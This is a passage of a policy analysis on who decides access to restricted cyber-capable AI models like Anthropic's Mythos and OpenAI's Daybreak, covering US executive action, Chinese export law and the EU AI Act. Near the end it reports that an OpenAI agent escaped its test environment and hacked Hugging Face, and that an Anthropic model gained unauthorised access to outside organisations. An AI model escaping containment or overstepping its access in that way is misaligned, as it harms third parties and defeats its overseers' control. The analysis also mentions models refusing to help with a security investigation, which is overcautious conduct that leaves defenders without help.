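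Anthropic's main reason for the rule is that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that their staff cannot easily refuse, wherever they work. It also feared that such companies would use Claude's outputs to train competing models (distillation). Its security argument and its commercial interest both favored preventing this. But the rule also had a financial cost. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive told the Financial Times it would affect revenue. Anthropic announced the rule as a change to its terms of service, nine months before the Commerce order, so an excluded firm had no government decision to challenge.

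OpenAI's terms for organisations prohibit using the service to assist "any sanctioned entities". They do not specify whose sanctions count, which could matter to a foreign customer whose government has a different list.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. By the following week, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had published an assessment of it. The institute found a significant advance in hacking ability but could not say for certain whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

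The rest of Europe had almost no access. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* cites a Politico survey of eight national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's BSI said it was in talks with Anthropic about the model, and the agency had not been able to test it.

The Decoder attributes the difference mainly to technical capacity. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff and £100 million in public funding, and it had already tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff but was struggling to hire as recently as the previous autumn. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, who suggested that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy, and called the AI Office "an unknown quantity".

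The British case supports company control, because a foreign agency with a good record got access early. But testing skill does not explain the treatment of businesses. Large American banks could use Mythos to look for holes in their systems, while European banks, many of them running old software, could not. (Some Europeans blamed EU law for the exclusion, which is a separate dispute.)

European politicians grew impatient. By 11 May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to the model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a hearing from a European Parliament committee, citing short notice. Thirty members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission asking for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. Sandro Gozi, a member of the Parliament, said that "Europe cannot depend on private companies or decisions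 taken outside Europe" to understand its own weaknesses.

OpenAI offered its restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber to the Commission, European governments and businesses. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads its work with governments, said AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". Osborne had an obvious interest in contrasting OpenAI with Anthropic, but this is a notable concession from an AI lab executive.

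Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May, and that weekend the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported the news on 1 June. This was only an offer, though many accounts treat it as the moment ENISA got access. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official confirmed the agency had no active access.

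The two sides still had to settle the terms. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes talks about how to secure the model on the European side. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, adds that they were negotiating how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used the model. Such monitoring makes the operator a good judge of misuse, but it is harder to accept for an agency whose work is confidential.

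*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the order of 12 June, some early partners, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the April preview, while ENISA was cut off. ENISA had no active access at the start of June, so it probably lost only the promise of access.

ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only. The Commission confirmed this on 10 September, three months after the first partners got the model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* cites a source who said the British institute had not received Mythos 5.1 either, so early access to one model had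 not secured access to the next.

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with OpenAI, which gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release. The comparison somewhat favors OpenAI, because Astra, unlike Mythos 5, was not limited to a small group of partners. But OpenAI had also offered Europeans its restricted cyber model in May, and MLex reports that ENISA had GPT-5.6-Cyber before Astra. Both companies were American and faced similar European institutions, but OpenAI was months quicker.

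It is hard to tell how much of the delay Anthropic caused. The White House opposed wider access in the spring, ENISA needed secure arrangements, and the export order stopped everything for 18 days. But Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and no public account fully explains why ENISA waited more than two months after that.

### Secrecy, self-interest and the replies

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote on the day of the April announcement that restricting Mythos to security researchers sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Many critics of Anthropic would agree that access should be restricted, but they object to a company choosing the members by itself. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Politico it was deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding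 how to handle such risks.

One objection is that outsiders can't see how the company chooses who gets access. The usual reply is that secrecy reduces the risk of leaks. Since Mythos runs on servers that Anthropic controls, the most likely leaks are stolen logins and lists of unrepaired flaws. That risk is a good reason to keep some members' names secret, because spies could use them to pick targets, but a much weaker reason to keep the selection criteria secret. RUSI also reports that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have been given. Fear of leaks hardly explains that, since the company has already decided to trust them.

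Commercial interest is harder to rule out. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Glasswing, and all three sold access to Mythos Preview through their cloud platforms. Anthropic can fairly answer that these companies run so much of the world's software that any sensible list would include them. That answer is weaker for organisations near the cut-off. If Anthropic had to choose between two similar European software makers, and only one was a large customer, nobody outside the company could check whether that influenced the choice.

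RUSI adds that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. Anthropic made its offer to ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act, but OpenAI included the AI Office in its offer.

The companies are more convincing when they say they cannot admit everyone at once. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, but it had admitted only about 200 organisations by June. It said it lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos's full hacking abilities, and knew of no other developer that had them. The organisations it had admitted were also finding flaws faster than people could check and repair them. Admitting more would have sent more reports to the same overworked maintainers, although this matters less when a bank wants to examine code that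 it wrote and can repair itself.

Anthropic also argued that defenders had little time. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A refused applicant who won an appeal after a year would gain very little. But long negotiations also use up that time. ENISA waited just over three months between the offer and the announcement that it had access, roughly a quarter to a half of the head start Anthropic thought defenders had.

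### Who can challenge the company's choice

The four questions of accountability give different results for Glasswing as it stood in June, for Daybreak, and for Anthropic's ownership rule.

| Question | Project Glasswing | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic's ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a published rule? | A general standard, without the security requirements | Tiers and a list of broad factors | Yes, including a 50% threshold |
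| Does the person refused learn the reason? | No published commitment | Common causes, but no details of the checks | No published commitment |
| Who hears a complaint? | No published procedure | OpenAI, if the refusal notice offers an appeal | Anthropic's own staff, if it has banned an account |
| What can that body order? | Nothing specified | OpenAI can reverse its own decision | Anthropic can restore the account |

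The ownership rule does best on the first question because a company can check its own share register against the threshold. But a firm that Anthropic wrongly believed to be under Chinese control would have to persuade Anthropic itself that it was mistaken.

Glasswing had no published appeals process, but ENISA could turn to the Commission and members of the European Parliament, who pressed its case for weeks. The Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference. Even if it did, an ordinary hospital or testing firm could not expect that kind of help.

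The companies could fix part of this problem without giving up control. They could tell refused organisations the reason in confidence and have someone outside the approval team review disputed cases within a few days. The reviewer could catch a mistaken identity check or a misread share register. But the reviewer would still work for the company, which is a serious weakness when the complaint is that the company favoured its own customers or kept out a competitor.

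## The case for letting the company's home government decide

Many people who object to an AI company choosing its own users would let its home government decide instead. That government already licenses exports of weapons, chips and other dangerous technology, and it has information and powers that an AI company lacks. Since June 2026 the US government has taken on part of this role, but mostly through requests to companies and documents it refuses to publish.

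### What a government can do that a company cannot

The strongest argument for letting the home government decide is that it has intelligence the company lacks. A company can check an applicant's passport, business registration and later requests to the model, but it can't intercept a foreign spy agency's messages. Anthropic had already given a South Korean telecommunications firm access to Mythos Preview when US officials suspected the firm of ties to China. If the firm did have such ties, an application form would probably not have revealed them. Officials often can't share such evidence without exposing how they got it, so a company with the final say may have to decide without the most important fact.

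A government can also hold competitors to the same rules. If Anthropic restricts access to a hacking model while a rival sells a similar one to anyone, Anthropic loses customers and the public is hardly safer. A law that applies to both companies removes this disadvantage of being cautious, and some companies want such a law. Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block high-risk models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

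Governments also answer to more people than companies do. In the United States, voters can remove an administration, Congress can question its officials, and courts can strike down its orders. The administration has to deal with the consequences abroad if criminals use an American model to shut down another country's hospitals.

Even strong critics of the Trump administration accept some of this. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to let presidents restrict a model temporarily. It recommends that disclosure and judicial review accompany that power.

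These advantages depend on how a government acts. Access to secret intelligence is a good reason to trust officials who have used it well, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no facts in his June letter to Anthropic. Voters can't judge a decision they never hear about, and the hospital in Portugal has no vote in the United States.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the suspension. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models before release.

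Under this framework, a developer can ask the government whether an unreleased model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides using the classified test. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also "collaborate" to choose trusted partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't say who has the final word if the developer and the government disagree about a partner.

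The 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, not the release to the public, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order*. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, so ordinary customers could wait much longer than a month.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the choice of the NSA, an intelligence agency, over a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA's expertise in breaking into computers makes it a competent judge of hacking tools. But it also spies on foreign networks, so a foreign applicant has reason to doubt its neutrality.

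Under Section 3(c), the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. As written, it therefore lets a company skip the whole process and release its model. Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, says the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. A company or user whom officials treat unfairly therefore can't sue under the order, though other laws may help them.

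### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The administration began influencing releases before it had finished the framework. In late June two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that officials acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

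OpenAI complied on 26 June, announcing a preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. He had already told staff in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear who chose the partners, since a company can share a list with the government for information or for approval. Axios' source described the partners as government-approved, and Yicai also reported that officials approved them one by one. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the preview appeared to include only US companies. If so, foreign customers could only wait for Washington to finish.

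The 12-day delay to the general release was short for a safety review and a minor inconvenience for most users, though it could matter a great deal to someone defending a network against an attack in progress. But the order had set a deadline of 1 August for creating a voluntary procedure, and in June neither OpenAI nor its customers could look up what officials were checking or when they had to finish.

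### Control of the partner lists

CNBC reported in mid-July that, according to two people familiar with the matter, Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises the report. One of CNBC's sources said the White House would decide through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse, announced that week, where agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws.

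A White House official told CNBC that companies take part by choice and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". This doesn't fully address the report, which was about customers. The government could let OpenAI choose a release date and still decide which companies may use the model before then.

The report probably overstates how far government control reaches. Anthropic and OpenAI still take applications directly and decide most of them. The top tier is the only one for which Anthropic says it reviews organisations together with the US government. Officials may well approve the partners for the most powerful unreleased models but not review every security team that applies to Daybreak.

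### The framework that nobody may read

On 4 August, White House staff presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The White House did not plan to publish it, and companies without an invitation could not learn its terms, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This sounds looser than the order, under which the NSA director applies a threshold for hacking ability alone. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and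 log who uses it. Various officials share the review, and no single office runs it.

The framework excludes open-weight models, so a developer can avoid the review by publishing its weights. This weakens the claim that a government can treat all rivals equally. But smaller developers aren't sure that the exclusion benefits them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

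Some secrecy is justified here, as it is for the names of some Glasswing members. If developers knew the exact threshold, they could tune a model to score just below it. That risk explains why the test is classified, but it is a poor reason to hide the definition of a covered model, how officials choose partners or the name of the person who decides. More than two dozen groups made a similar distinction in a letter to Trump on 9 September (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accepted that the government might withhold parts of the framework but asked it to disclose the standards and structure. The groups ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

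### Whether this is licensing without a statute

Critics on the left and right say the government has created a licensing system in practice while denying it on paper. Their argument has four premises:

1. Officials ask developers to hold back finished models.
2. Developers cannot safely refuse.
3. Officials then decide who gets a model early and when everyone else may have it.
4. A company that needs official permission to release a product needs a licence, and Congress has passed no law requiring one for AI models.

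Nobody seriously disputes that officials asked OpenAI to wait, since OpenAI said so in its own announcement.

People disagree about whether OpenAI could have refused to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress regards the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to the developer of every later model. 高 reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the system "soft compliance" and says companies cannot refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic lost access to its models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government does not need coercive powers, because Anthropic and OpenAI have let government testers examine models before release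 since 2024. This shows that companies will accept testing without a threat. Still, Altman called the restricted launch "bad news", and OpenAI agreed to it only two weeks after the government had shut down Anthropic's best models.

The White House's denial responds to the third premise. It may be accurate in a narrow sense, because officials made a request, OpenAI chose to comply, and no agency issued a formal permit. But OpenAI held the model back from the public until the administration was satisfied, as a permit would have required. The evidence about partner lists is weaker, because it comes mainly from unnamed sources.

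Just Security argues that the administration could lawfully have created mandatory licensing only by relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new one from Congress. It expects courts to stop any attempt to do so without one. Congress has already let the Commerce Department require licences for exports, and a defender of the administration could cite that power. But even if serving a model to a foreigner counts as an export, that gives no obvious basis for delaying a launch to American customers. Courts may have little chance to rule, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge and would be suing officials whose goodwill it needs for its next model.

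The argument is persuasive about June and July but less certain about the months since, because outsiders don't know how often officials have delayed a model or rejected a partner. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra widely by early September, so the system does not keep every powerful model from the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market group, told Fortune that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's rules, though the evidence is stronger for "arbitrary" than for "burdensome".

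Some critics want fewer controls, while others want Congress to write them into law. The House sponsors of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put a civilian agency in charge. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order already provides for a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory system would need.

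### What foreigners can ask for

Trump ordered the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A US agency therefore has instructions to help a small hospital in Kansas, but not one in Portugal.

The order does not restrict trusted partners to American organisations, and in the spring the administration approved many foreign members of Anthropic's list. Foreign applicants can therefore gain access if officials agree, but they have no published criteria to meet and no procedure for objecting to a refusal. They may not even learn that officials were involved, because the refusal would come from the company.

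An allied government is somewhat better off, because its ministers can call Washington. But after the August meeting, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. In mid-October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A reported American request to stop sharing models with Britain gave allies a practical reason to worry.

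### The senators' nine questions

On 3 August five Democratic senators sent the administration nine questions about its powers over AI models and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. The letter, released by Sen. Schiff's office, is a useful checklist because it covers both the legal basis of the system and its effects on users. No reply has become public, though the administration may have answered privately. Other documents and press reports cover only some of the questions.

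| What the senators asked for | What the public knew by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The standards for restricting a model | A vague definition of covered models, from unnamed sources |
| The legal authority, including for foreigners inside the US | Commerce cited export powers in June; no stated authority for the framework |
| The agencies and officials responsible | The NSA director decides which models are covered; several offices share the review |
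| Any role for independent experts in the testing | None announced |
| Notice, rebuttal and appeal for companies | No published procedure |
| Criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions | Only the conditions of Anthropic's June settlement, from a letter reporters saw |
| The authority for changes that officials request informally, and how they record them | Nothing |
| Steps to protect allied users and foreign staff | Nothing |
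| Whether the policy drives customers to Chinese models | No published assessment |

Even full answers would not have told foreign users how to contest a decision. The senators wanted the administration to avoid disrupting allied users, but they asked about appeals only for "affected companies", by which they seem to have meant developers.

The senators' concern about Chinese models rests on mixed evidence. They wrote that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. Investors evidently expected the lab to gain, but this doesn't show that customers switched. The senators also described a company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models, because American models refused to help. Those refusals came from the American companies' safeguards. The senators suggested that such companies were overcorrecting out of fear of the government,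 which is possible but hard to prove.

Other attempts to get answers have had little more success. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. It asked for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the trusted partners. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that Trump had ordered officials to classify only the test, and that the framework appeared to be unclassified because the government had shown it to private companies.

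According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government agreed to a deal with Protect Democracy in September but then declined to produce the key documents. On 30 October it gave the group a list of 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them. The list, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), includes a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

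The government withheld the framework under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged communications within the government. The third does not seem to fit a finished policy that officials went over with more than a dozen companies. A court could still order the government to release some of the framework, but as of early December it apparently remained secret.

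CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, says CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reporting to the White House could speed up decisions by people who need the test results. It could also make it harder for a tester to tell the White House that a model from a company it dislikes is safe.

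### When the operator is Chinese

The Chinese government has comparable powers over developers based in China. Under the Export Control Law of 2020, it can require a licence for goods, technologies and services, including when a Chinese company supplies them to a foreigner. Article 12 lets officials notify an exporter that an unlisted item now needs a licence because it may endanger national security. The US Commerce Department gave Anthropic a similar notice in its "is informed" letter.

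Article 9 allows temporary controls on unlisted items, which officials must announce publicly and review within two years. A company refused a licence can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final and can't be appealed in court.

China has already treated an algorithm as a controlled export. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's permission to transfer the technology behind TikTok's video feed. The government could list an AI model in the same way, but it is as debatable in China as in the United States whether answering a foreigner's question over the internet counts as an export.

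Other Chinese laws affect what happens once a foreigner has access. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, which could include handing over what foreign users typed. Rules issued in 2021 bar people who find an unpublished software flaw from giving the details to foreigners other than the product's maker. If regulators applied these rules to a hosted AI model, its operator might be free to tell a foreign manufacturer about a flaw in the manufacturer's patient monitors, but not to tell the Portuguese hospital that uses them.

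China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly protect the domestic market. A developer must pass a security assessment before offering certain services to the public in mainland China, but the rules do not cover services it offers only abroad.

No Chinese developer is known to run a programme like Glasswing or Daybreak for users abroad. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have released many of their leading models as open weights. Alibaba has kept some of its largest models, such as Qwen3-Max, on its own servers, but sells access to them as an ordinary cloud service. These companies are trying to win customers abroad and have little commercial reason to turn them away.

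This could change as Chinese models improve. The Next Web reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Beijing could order a developer to cut off foreign users of a hosted model or keep its next model's weights private, but it could not take back weights already downloaded abroad.

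## The case for giving the user's own government a say

The strongest reason for giving the user's own government a say over access is that it answers to the people who are harmed when access is refused. Suppose an American operator refuses to let a Portuguese hospital use its powerful AI model for defence, and attackers then use the same model to shut the hospital down. The patients can help vote out the Portuguese government, but they have no vote in the United States.

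A company can harm people abroad by approving a customer that exposes them to attack or by refusing one that would have protected them. People who face such serious harm should be able to hold someone involved in the decision to account. They can't dismiss the company's directors or the home state's president. Some can sue the company, but a lawsuit usually settles one dispute without changing the general policy. That leaves their own government, which they can fairly blame only for decisions it had some power to influence.

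The user's government also knows things that the operator doesn't. Officials in Lisbon are more likely than a company in San Francisco to know that dozens of Portuguese clinics rely on the same small software supplier.

This argument supports giving the user's government a say more than it supports giving it a veto. If every country could block a release everywhere, the most cautious government would decide for the whole world. The argument is also weak where elections are not free. Citizens there can't hold their own government to account either, and that government may want to use a hacking model to break into journalists' phones.

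### When EU law reaches a foreign company

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the fullest attempt to give users' governments a say. It lets 27 countries act together through the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises the most capable models. The Commission is less directly accountable to voters than their national governments are, but the European Parliament can force it to resign and the EU's courts can annul its decisions.

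Under its current text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, the EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. By the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

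The law presumes that a model above 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm. The company must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law firm CMS writes in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that there is little doubt Mythos would fall into this category.

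A company based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The AI Office then has a contact in the EU who must keep the technical documents and cooperate with the office. The representative can't hand over a model stored on servers in Virginia, so the EU still depends on the company to comply.

A company's main reason to obey is to avoid a fine. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request for information, even if its model is safe.

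### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* pages describe three powers. All three articles use the word "request", but a company that ignores a request risks a fine.

| Power | When the AI Office or the Commission can use it | What the company must do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | To check whether a company is obeying the Act | Supply documents and other information by a deadline | Requests to several companies since August |
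| Article 92 | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Open the model to testing, including its source code | None made public |
| Article 93 | When "necessary and appropriate" | Comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None made public |

The testing power is broad. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers ask for the model's weights, or for all the access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. European officials had to negotiate with Anthropic over such monitoring before ENISA got access to Mythos, but in a formal evaluation the Commission could settle much of this by issuing a decision.

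In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a full case if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. Before fining a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and give access to its file. Anthropic had no comparable chance to respond to written evidence before the US order of June 2026.

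These protections cover the company, and a user who is refused access has nothing similar. Under Article 93, the Commission can take a model off the European market, but it can't force a company to offer one there. Article 92 lets the Commission's testers access a model, but they can't use that access to defend a hospital. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes new channels for complaints, including one for businesses that build products on someone else's model. The hospital in Portugal could write to the AI Office too, but refusing it access does not in itself break the Act.

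### What the AI Office has done so far

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, but Mythos, announced in April 2026, is too new to qualify for this extension.

The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes, which took effect on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned systems that generate certain sexual images. The Commission's updated text marks no changes to Articles 91, 92 or 93. The detailed rules on testing took effect on 10 August.

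Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient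 and sent formal requests.

If the answers are also insufficient, Article 92 would let the Office test the models itself. By early December, it had not publicly done so for any model, gated or not. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 because Anthropic invited it to join Project Glasswing.

The EU AI Office may never need its strongest powers, because a company that expects a formal demand has a reason to cooperate earlier. The European Commission calls technical talks with companies "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when those talks fail. But the Office has limited staff. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, far fewer than the British institute's technical staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

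### Is a withheld model on the EU market?

Whether the AI Office can act against a gated model depends largely on whether the company has placed it on the EU market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the legal definition, under which a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's examples, listed by the law firm Freshfields, include offering a model through an API or a cloud service and copying it onto a customer's own computers.

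None of these examples requires a public launch. If Anthropic gave one bank in Frankfurt access to Mythos through an API, it would very probably be placing the model on the EU market, even if the bank paid nothing. Free access for a public agency such as ENISA is less clearly commercial.

The AI Office could also argue that the law treats Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as one model, since they share the same underlying model. Anthropic would then have placed Mythos 5 on the EU market when it first offered Fable 5 to Europeans.

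The case is harder if an operator has approved only firms in the United States and blocks European connections to every version of the model. Suppose an American software company uses the model to repair a flaw in its patient monitors, then sends the repair to the hospital in Portugal. Article 2 of the AI Act covers foreign companies if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union", and the repair could count as such output. But that clause applies to AI systems, which combine a model with other software. The powers in Articles 91 to 93 apply to companies that provide models. The Act could therefore cover the American company's system without giving the AI Office any power to inspect the model behind it.

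An operator that withholds a model from Europe may still have to follow the EU's AI Act if it needs the model to run another service it sells there. The Commission's FAQ says that a model is on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes essential to a service for other people. Pistillo considers such a broad reading possible but doubts that it fits the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market". The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

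Suppose a criminal steals an American customer's login and uses the model to attack the hospital. CMS considers it unclear whether the Act applies when an operator has blocked its model in the EU but someone uses it to hack systems there. The Act arguably does apply, because the attack code runs on a computer in Portugal, so the output is used in the EU, and the Act exists partly to prevent this kind of harm. But the Act's introduction refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", and an operator that blocked Europe intended no such thing. The second argument looks stronger in a case against the operator. If a foreign intelligence agency made the attack, the Act would probably not apply, since it excludes systems kept off the EU market whose output is used there exclusively for national security.

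The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic raises a similar problem. Lawyers told reporters that the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research. Article 2 excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". An escaped agent did reach the real world, but the phrase seems to refer to planned trials, and the escape was unplanned. The AI Office has a better argument if the company later sold the model in Europe because, as Pistillo notes, the duty to control systemic risks covers a model's whole life, including its development before release.

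Even if the Commission won the argument over scope, its strongest order, a ban from the European market, would achieve little against a model the company was not offering there. A fine would still hurt a company that sells other models in Europe.

### Whether regulation kept Mythos out of Europe

Some critics argue that the AI Act made Europe's position worse. Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry, makes this argument in an article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. Placing a model like Mythos on the EU market would require documentation, risk assessments and adversarial testing, and would expose its developer to large fines. Anthropic might avoid all of this by keeping Mythos in a closed preview. Ilves concludes that excluding Europe was a rational choice.

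Timing makes the argument more plausible. CMS says that companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including Anthropic, must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before they place such a model on the market. Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to its first partners largely to find flaws quickly, and it had little to gain commercially from adding a few European agencies, so even a small legal burden might have deterred it. RUSI also noted that the companies are wary of regulators, which supports the argument.

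But Ilves infers Anthropic's motive from its incentives and cites no statement by the company. The article gives two other causes: Washington's distrust of its allies and Europe's lack of a trusted body to test sensitive models.

The order of events also counts against regulation as the main cause. All the first members of Anthropic's programme were American, so it also excluded companies in countries with no law like the AI Act. OpenAI offered Europeans its own restricted cyber model in May, under the same law, and Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, a month after the Commission gained the power to issue fines. If fear of fines had been decisive, access should have become harder after August.

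*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the law already applies to foreign developers and that Europe mainly lacks the technical capacity to enforce it. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on developers' reports. Ilves warns that "delaying a potential fine does not build a secure testing lab" and also wants such a lab, along with a confidential route for testing models under the Act.

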